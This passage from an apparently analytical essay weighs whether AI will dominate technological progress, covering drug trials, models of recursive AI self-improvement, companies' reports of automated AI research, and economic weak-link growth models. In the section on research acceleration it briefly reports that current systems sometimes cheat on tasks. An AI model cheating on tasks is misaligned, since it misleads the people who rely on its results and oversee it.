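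During those decades chemists learned to make and screen far more compounds, and the cost of sequencing DNA collapsed. Scannell and colleagues suggested several reasons why output per dollar fell anyway. A new drug has to improve on the good, cheap ones that already exist, and regulators have become more cautious. Companies may also have put too much faith in screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target. AI carries the same risk because it makes it easy to produce even more molecules. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, too early for modern AI to have been the reason.

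Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls to 0.4 + 8 = 8.4 years, a saving of 30%. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years. If discovery took 18 months, as claimed for rentosertib, the total would be 9.5 years.

But AI could raise the number of drugs approved without shortening any trial. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, often because they don't work well enough or have harmful side effects. Suppose 100 candidates enter trials each year and 10 eventually win approval. The table shows the results of several changes once they have taken full effect.

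| What changes | Years per drug | Drugs approved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 |
| Discovery is ten times faster | 8.4 | 10 |
| The success rate doubles to 20% | 12 | 20 |
| Three times as many candidates enter trials | 12 | 30 |
| All three | 8.4 | 60 |

A higher success rate is the most valuable of these improvements. If testing a candidate costs $100 million on average, an approved drug costs $1 billion in trials at a 10% success rate and $500 million at 20%. Halving the cost would undo nine years of Eroom's law. Running three times as many trials, by contrast, would take three times as many patients and three times as much money, and companies would struggle to find enough patients for rare-disease trials.

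AI that only designs better molecules might not raise the success rate much. A molecule can block its target perfectly and still fail because the target has little to do with the disease. Rentosertib is therefore a more interesting test than an AI-designed drug for a well-established target.

#### Could the trials themselves get shorter?

Amodei thinks trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. This makes statistical sense, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (size of the effect)². A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, so a trial of 2,000 people could shrink to 500, and researchers could recruit them sooner.

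His main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which reached patients in about nine months. He thinks they should have taken about two, and that a year from start to finish is realistic for highly effective drugs. But the pandemic allowed unusually fast development. Governments paid for much of the work in advance, and so many people were catching the disease that researchers could soon compare infections in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Researchers can't tell whether a drug prevents dementia until people in the placebo group develop it, however well the drug works.

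This matters a great deal to Amodei's forecast, because medicine advances partly by learning from one generation of drugs how to make the next. At 12 years per drug, a century has room for about eight successive generations. A decade would have room for ten if each took one year, which would make his compressed century plausible for medicine, but for only one if each took 8.4 years. The real difference is smaller, because researchers can learn from early results before a trial ends. Even so, faster discovery would not be enough to fulfill his forecast without much shorter trials, or cell models and simulations good enough to replace many of them.

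His argument about what happens after approval is stronger. Most of the slow steps in medicine come before approval. Doctors and patients generally use medicines that work, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in other parts of the economy may cause less delay here.

### Evidence that would settle the question

So far, AI has transformed one important step in biology, the prediction of protein shapes, and is speeding up the search for enzymes and drugs. The treatments that have changed medicine most in recent years did not come from AI. This fits the wave view better than the dominant-driver view, although Amodei could reasonably say that his forecast is about AI that nobody has built yet.

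We can check this against his own estimate of one major discovery a year. If AI were driving biology, several new tools as important as CRISPR would start to appear each year, most of them found or designed by AI. Biology would be advancing beside AI if such tools kept arriving about once a year and mostly came from people studying unusual microbes.

Drug trials offer a more exact test, but a slow one. Suppose 30% of ordinary drugs pass the middle stage of trials, where researchers first look for a benefit in patients. If AI raised that to 60%, comparing about 40 AI-discovered drugs with 40 others would probably reveal the difference. If AI raised it only to 45%, researchers would need about 160 of each. We can't tell from one promising trial of 71 people which figure is closer to the truth, or whether AI makes any difference.

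The comparison would also have to be fair. Companies that use AI might choose easier diseases, and they have an incentive to call a drug "AI-discovered" if it succeeds and to say less about AI if it fails. Researchers could reduce both problems by registering AI's role in each drug before its trials begin. They would need to start soon, because once every laboratory uses AI, there will be no new drugs developed without it to compare.

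## Does AI research speed itself up?

If AI ever takes over a whole field of research, AI research is a likely first. AI developers can often test a change to their software in hours, while drug researchers may wait years to learn whether a drug works. AI developers also do nearly all their work on computers and have many clear measures of success.

This question matters most because no earlier general-purpose technology did much of the research that improved it. Electric light let engineers work later, but people still had to think of better generators. Computers are the closest precedent, since engineers have long used them to design faster chips, but chipmakers still needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. If AI did nearly all the work of improving AI, progress would no longer depend on how many researchers companies could hire, which has not happened in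 any earlier technology wave.

### The feedback model

The usual model follows *software efficiency*, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The model has three steps:

1. When ideas get harder to find, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before, by a factor of 2^(1/r).
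2. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long later ones would take.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
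| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Tenth | 174 months | 12 months | 3 months |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. At r = 1.25, each takes about 0.87 times as long, so progress accelerates. Some limit must eventually stop this acceleration, because otherwise the formula would give infinitely many doublings in less than eight years.

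Full automation of AI research would therefore not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good assumed would follow. It could still cause a large one-off jump when the automated researchers started work. Whether progress kept accelerating after that would depend on *r* and on whether anything besides research effort was in short supply.

### Estimates of *r*

The most prominent recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

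Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates of *r* that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI in 2025. For three areas of AI research, the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate. But the 90% ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is high enough across the whole range.

Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates to calculate how fast AI would improve if it did all its own research and nothing else held it back. They start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times faster than it is now.

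That calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace. With the same *r* but MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for duplicated work, the tenfold speed-up takes about two and a half years. That would still be very fast, so the value of *r* matters much more than this assumption.

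There are several reasons to distrust the estimates of *r*:

- *Computing power grew at the same time as research effort.* Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may really have come from bigger computers, which would make *r* too high.
- *Researchers are hard to count.* Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in each area, which can leave out people in neighbouring fields who also contributed.
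- *The estimates measure the efficiency of training.* The number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the efficiency of running a finished model, and nobody knows whether *r* is the same for both.
- *They leave out some kinds of progress.* Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, so *r* could also be too low.

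In a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse used values for technology in general that imply an *r* of only about 0.3. Research on AI software would need unusually high returns for *r* to reach 1.2 or more. It may have them, since the field is young and software costs almost nothing to copy, but the gap between the two figures is another reason for caution. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the loop only about an even chance of sustaining itself.

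*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives newer estimates that are just as uncertain. AI can speed up AI research by doing the tasks it already does with less computing power (efficiency) or by learning to do more of the tasks (capability). The estimated returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, both high enough for an intelligence explosion, but the 95% ranges are 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. The much higher estimate for capability suggests that models which only count AI researchers may leave out the more important route, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace a brilliant one.

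### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

Researchers usually have to test new ideas for training AI, which takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model.

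AI systems doing research could far outnumber human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

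If a company with 2,000 researchers added 20 million AI researchers but no computing power for experiments, each researcher would have about a ten-thousandth as much of that computing power as before. Each researcher's share would be even smaller in practice, because running the AI researchers also takes computing power.

Whether this would stop the loop depends largely on how small a useful experiment can be. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. The limited data available suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not solve that problem, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full-scale training by the same proportion.

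But developers can already learn some things about large models from very small ones. Better AI researchers might learn more from each experiment, or find improvements that need no experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed and that more data is needed.

Some improvements also work only on large computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

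capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more computers.

But developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected larger computers every year. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suited the computers they had. This reply is reasonable, although nobody knows how many such methods are left to find.

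Companies can also buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from more capable AI could pay for further growth. This loop is slower because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Scarce computing power is the best reason to doubt that software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. AI companies could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning research teams different numbers of people and amounts of computing power, then comparing their progress. That would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest companies could at least ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

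### How quickly can AI produce its successor?

Each turn of the loop also takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the *generation time* and thinks researchers have neglected it. Many models treat improvement as continuous, so a better system immediately starts improving itself further. In practice, developers have to finish an improvement and put it to use before it can help with the next one.

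The most extreme forecasts depend on how long each generation of AI takes. If every generation takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number can occur before any given date. Each can add only a finite amount, so capability may rise steeply but cannot become infinite by that date. Infinite capability would require generation times to shrink quickly towards zero.

Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, computing speed would be infinite after four years. But nobody can design and manufacture a new chip in a few seconds, so the process would stop accelerating long before then.

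The biggest training runs can now take three months or more. If each doubling of efficiency needed a new three-month run, the acceleration in the r = 1.25 example would end at the eleventh doubling, nearly six years after the start. By then efficiency would have risen about a thousandfold, and it would keep rising 16-fold a year. But a single run could achieve more than one doubling, and developers can improve some parts of a system without retraining it, so three months isn't a firm limit.

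Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. Once the time between AI generations can't get any shorter, progress continues at a fast but steady rate, then levels off as improvements run out. It could level off well before AI reaches any ultimate limit of intelligence, for example because the training data doesn't cover some skills.

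Ord's argument is convincing, but it counts more against infinite growth than against the view that AI is the dominant driver of other technologies. AI that improved a thousandfold in a few years and then levelled off could still transform every other field of research. The argument does show that accelerating progress is not enough to infer a mathematical singularity, though people often make that inference. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, we still couldn't conclude that a singularity was coming.

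### What AI companies report about their own research

Figures from 2026 show that AI companies now use AI for a large part of their research. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that Claude "leads" | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
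| Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff with Claude | About 4 times as high | Anthropic's staff |
| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Workers surveyed by METR |
| Share of research computing used to run coding AI | 100 times as high after six months | OpenAI |

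Claude "leads" a piece of work when it completes it with only high-level human supervision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports that Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders have reason to check them. Even so, the share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which is too large a change to dismiss as rounding error or a shift in staff mood.

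The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real speed-up could be smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking the results, or larger if AI also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

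Productivity figures can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. If programming takes half the time of a project and AI makes it four times faster, the whole project goes only 1.6 times faster. Lines of code are an even worse measure, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Staff could therefore report a fourfold gain even though Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, find no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

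In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is more modest than the system's name suggests, and people still chose the priorities. Chan and colleagues add that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or can't complete them, so people have to step in. GPT-6, for example, failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

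At least one AI system has carried out a whole research project. Chan and colleagues describe how it came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can be less demanding than the main conference, and one accepted paper can't show how often such a system would succeed.

Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving too. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is again a company's measurement of its own models, but many people expected research judgement to remain human for longer than programming.

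### Are the gains large enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI is already improving AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their reasoning, with rounded figures, goes like this:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so doubling efficiency takes about twice as much research effort.
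2. Doubling efficiency raises the best model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For progress not to slow down, a model that scores 4.5 points higher must be able to double research effort again. Each point therefore has to make research roughly 15% more productive.

They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. If Anthropic's staff have become four times as productive since then, each point has increased their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

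Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough, and modest changes to its assumptions can reverse the answer:

- If the staff are really only twice as productive, each point has added about 4%, far below the threshold.
- If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19%, and the loop may already be strong enough.
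- One estimate puts the growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would pass.

The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for ruling out an acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept its result and add that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

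Forecasts have varied widely. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance, and highly accurate forecasters an 8% chance, that growth in effective training compute would triple its pace by 2029. The survey predates much of the evidence above. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

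### Would faster AI research make AI better at everything?

AI could accelerate its own development without accelerating much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. An AI system can quickly test whether a new algorithm runs faster and learn from the result, but it can't test a cancer treatment or a change to a school curriculum in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slower progress in messier fields.

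Even the narrow loop might run only in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's share to almost zero would nearly double overall efficiency, but improving it further would add almost nothing. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process or people improved it themselves.

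The dominant-driver view depends on broad improvement in AI capabilities, but not strictly on the feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument relies on AI research effort, which could grow about 25-fold a year on existing trends. A strong loop would make their forecast come true sooner, but with a narrow one, biologists would have much faster software while their experiments remained slow.

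## Do slow sectors and slow adoption limit what AI can do?

Slow experiments in biology are one case of a problem that could affect the whole economy. If a product needs many steps to go right, the worst step limits the value of all the others. In 1993 Kremer, the economist who linked population growth to technology, built a theory of economic development on this idea. He named it after the O-ring, the type of rubber seal that cold weather made brittle before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Charles Jones calls the limiting steps *weak links*. Conversable Economist compares the steps to the parts of a car, some of which could withstand 300 miles an hour while others would fail at much lower speeds.

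Weak links can protect jobs as well as hold back growth. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are more radiologists now than there were then, and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so AI's help with one part of the job can make the rest more valuable.

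In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described what economists now call *Baumol's cost disease*. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. Concert halls still have to raise musicians' pay, or fewer people would become musicians, so tickets become more expensive compared with factory goods.

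Suppose a haircut and a shirt each take an hour of work, and people always buy one of each. If shirt-making becomes ten times faster, the pair takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, and the economy can supply about 1.8 times as many pairs. Haircuts now take up 91% of the work. If shirt-making becomes ten times faster again, output rises by only another 9%.

### What automating part of the work can achieve

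The same reasoning works for any number of tasks if output is their *harmonic mean*. With *n* equally important tasks that produce amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

output = n ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

If every task starts at 1, output is also 1. When AI makes a task effectively free, people can have unlimited amounts of it, and its term in the brackets falls to zero. If a share *s* of the tasks is free, output is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Automating half the tasks can therefore multiply output by at most 2, automating 90% by at most 10, and automating 99% by at most 100.

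*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a more general formula:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, more of one task can't make up for any shortage of another, just as extra wheels can't replace a missing engine. The harmonic mean is the case where σ = 0.5.

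| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Largest gain, σ = 0.3 | Largest gain, σ = 0.5 | Largest gain, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 99% | 7.2-fold | 100-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

If σ is 1 or higher, making a single task free would make total output unlimited. That is hard to believe, because people need food as well as software.

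Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If all software became free, output would rise by about 2% with the harmonic mean, and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work at no cost. They assume that this work accounts for half of what workers now earn, or a third of the economy. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by only about 19%.

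That figure looks too low, because it assumes that displaced workers do nothing else. If they could all do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Moving everyone to the remaining tasks would multiply each gain in the table by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), so the harmonic mean would allow fourfold output at 50% and a hundredfold at 90%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this larger formula for the limit that human researchers place on AI research. The gain for the economy probably lies between the two, since few accountants could retrain as electricians in a month.

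In this calculation, both sides can be right at different stages. Suppose AI takes over another 2% of all tasks every year, and total output is the harmonic mean of the output of each task. Output then grows by about 2% a year at first, by 4% a year when AI does half the tasks and by 20% a year when it does 90% of them. AI would look like a normal technology for the first 25 years. Twenty years later growth would be close to explosive, even though AI was still taking over tasks at the same rate.

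Long-run growth depends on whether AI ever takes over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that several decades from now, people may still be looking after dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings or running kindergartens. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, but if none do, growth can explode. Even a permanent limit might not matter for a long time if output could rise a hundredfold before reaching it.

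### How strong are the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms can replace workers with machines, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

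This is good evidence about computers, but AI may be able to do many tasks that computers couldn't. Machines' share of spending then falls as the tasks they already do get cheaper, but rises as they take over new ones. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the second effect outweighs the first even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. This result is theoretical and depends on machines continuing to improve at the tasks they are about to take over.

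Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken on new tasks. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines did in each period, and the answers implied a share of 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic", so the 87% is a rough figure. But it is plausible that new tasks mattered a lot, which suggests that the breadth of AI's abilities matters more for growth than further gains at tasks it already does well.

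They then simulate the future in a model where automation helps produce ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

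Weak links therefore don't refute the dominant-driver view, though they could delay what it predicts by decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. The fastest scenario in the Jones and Tonetti paper, whose numbers are still preliminary, is 13% growth by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30%, mainly from expecting automation to happen sooner. The past can't settle this, because even the computer industry never had machines that could do most of a researcher's thinking.

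Some weak links may also be less permanent than they look. Coey (2025) finds it ironic that Baumol chose a string quartet to illustrate stagnant productivity, since recordings have become a good substitute for most live performances. Baumol conceded in 1967 that mass media had raised productivity spectacularly in this way. No recording or robot can satisfy people who want a live human performer, so growth may depend partly on how often people insist on one.

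Jones adds that bottlenecks may limit AI's benefits without limiting its dangers. A process that depends on every step fails if one step fails, so someone who used AI to break into a bank's software or a virology laboratory could do great damage even if AI had hardly changed most of the economy.

### Why forecasts differ so much

The best-known low estimate is from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). To estimate the productivity gain, he multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, a method based on Hulten's theorem. AI could help with about 20% of work by value, and he estimates that using it will be worthwhile for about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of the total. With an average cost saving of about 14%, total factor productivity would rise by roughly 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. MIT's *What do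 we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for output as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

His estimate is small mainly because he expects AI to do little. Even if 4.6% of tasks became free, the harmonic mean would give a gain of only about 5%. With easier substitution (σ = 0.75), the gain would be about 15%. He assumes that AI's effect comes from savings on existing tasks, and that these savings are roughly as large as the early studies found. That was a reasonable starting point for the AI of 2024, but it leaves out new products, faster scientific discovery and better models.

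Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar method but questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data. They calculated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, ten times his estimate. Even in a simple calculation, the result depends heavily on judgements about which tasks AI can do profitably.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, allows for much larger effects because AI improves as the economy grows. It works as a loop:

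1. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective computing power.
2. More computing power lets AI do more kinds of task, and lets firms run more "digital workers" on each.
3. Output rises, and people invest part of the extra output in AI.

GATE has no single forecast because users choose their own assumptions. The model accounts for weak links, the cost of building quickly, and limits on energy. Jones and Tonetti list it among the models in which explosive growth is possible.

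| Input | Acemoglu | Jones and Tonetti | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | About 5% in ten years | Grows with new ideas | Grows with computing power, possibly to all of it |
| Does extra output pay for more automation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Period | Ten years | Many decades | The whole transition to advanced AI |

The gap between GATE's results and Acemoglu's comes mainly from the share of work that AI takes over, and secondly from whether the proceeds pay for better AI. Someone who accepted GATE's economics but expected AI to stop improving tomorrow could still reach results close to Acemoglu's.

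Other assumptions in GATE probably also push it towards fast growth. A benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions and, in the standard version, knows exactly what AI will be able to do. The list of tasks never changes, so people don't invent new jobs that only they can do. Because the model leaves out other technologies and all productivity growth unrelated to AI, it can show how large AI's effect might be, but not whether AI matters more than any other technology, such as biotechnology.

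### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median person in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, above the 2% that most official forecasters predict.

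They also asked what would happen if AI progress were "rapid". In this scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers in 2030, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that can do nearly any job in a home or factory, as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, while the AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%.

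Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Economists and AI experts both put the chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030 at just over 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth, which included decades of delay with earlier technologies, the years it takes to build power stations, and ageing populations. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

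If AI made half of all tasks free by 2050 and σ were 0.3, the weak-links formula would put output about 35% above its old path. That would add 1.2 percentage points a year, raising growth from 2% to about 3.2%, which is close to the economists' forecast of 3.5%. An economist could reasonably expect this if robots and institutions took twenty years to catch up with AI. But 3.5% seems low for a world in which machines could already do nearly everything in 2030. The economists' typical 80% range for 2050 was also wide, from 1% to 7%.

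### First use and reorganised work

People have started using generative AI much faster than they took up the internet, which itself spread far faster than electric lighting. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, about twice the internet's share at a similar stage. But most of electricity's benefit came only after factories had reorganised, and we don't yet know whether firms will reorganise around AI any faster.

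Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about any business function. The old question produced much lower figures, so a graph that joined the two series would show a jump caused by the change in wording.

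McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows a clearer gap between use and results. Among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Managers reported these figures themselves, and some of the agents may be too new to have affected profits.

Software is a useful case because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulations. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Weak links could explain the smaller rise in releases, because somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works. If writing code were 36% of the work of releasing a program, and programmers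 did that part 2.8 times faster, releases would rise by about 30%. Downloads could lag because users have only so much time for new programs.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals about 0.1% of world output. Customers clearly find AI worth paying for, but the total is still too small for us to infer much about economic growth.

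Hiring may show early signs of reorganisation. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford first found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, and in their August 2026 update the gap was 19%. But Karger and colleagues also cite a Danish study that found a similar decline with no strong link to whether the employer had adopted AI, so something else may explain part of the fall.

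Productivity statistics are the slowest to show change. ITIF puts growth in American output per hour at 1.6% a year since 2007. Acemoglu's effect of 0.07 percentage points would be impossible to see in these figures, because productivity growth often changes by a full point from one year to the next. Even Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points would take several years to confirm.

### What to expect by 2030

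Few people who hold any of the three views have published forecasts for these series, so the table gives rough expectations that follow from their arguments.

| Series | Latest figure | Wave view | Normal-technology view | Dominant-driver view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in US output per hour | 1.6% a year since 2007 | Back towards 2.3% | Little change | 3% or more and rising, if general AI has arrived |
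| US firms using AI | 22% | Most firms | Most firms, often for minor tasks | Most firms, with AI doing much of the work |
| Companies reporting an effect on profit | 37% | A steady rise | A slow rise, well behind use | A sharp rise, starting with software and AI companies |
| Rise in software releases compared with coding | About a sixth as large | The gap narrows as firms reorganise | The gap stays wide | The gap closes quickly as AI takes over testing and planning |

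The 2.3% figure comes from ITIF, which expects AI to bring growth closer to its old rate if AI proves to be a true general-purpose technology. Growth of 3% by 2030 would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view. Growth of 1.6% would be weaker evidence against the dominant-driver view, because several of that view's supporters don't expect general AI until the 2030s and said in 2025 that early 2029 would look much the same.

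The last row could give an answer sooner, because software needs no clinical trials or new factories. If AI can remove the weak links anywhere, it should remove them in software first. If programmers in 2030 produce ten times as much code but people use hardly any more software, it would be hard to argue that hospitals and building sites are about to change faster.

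## What each view recommends

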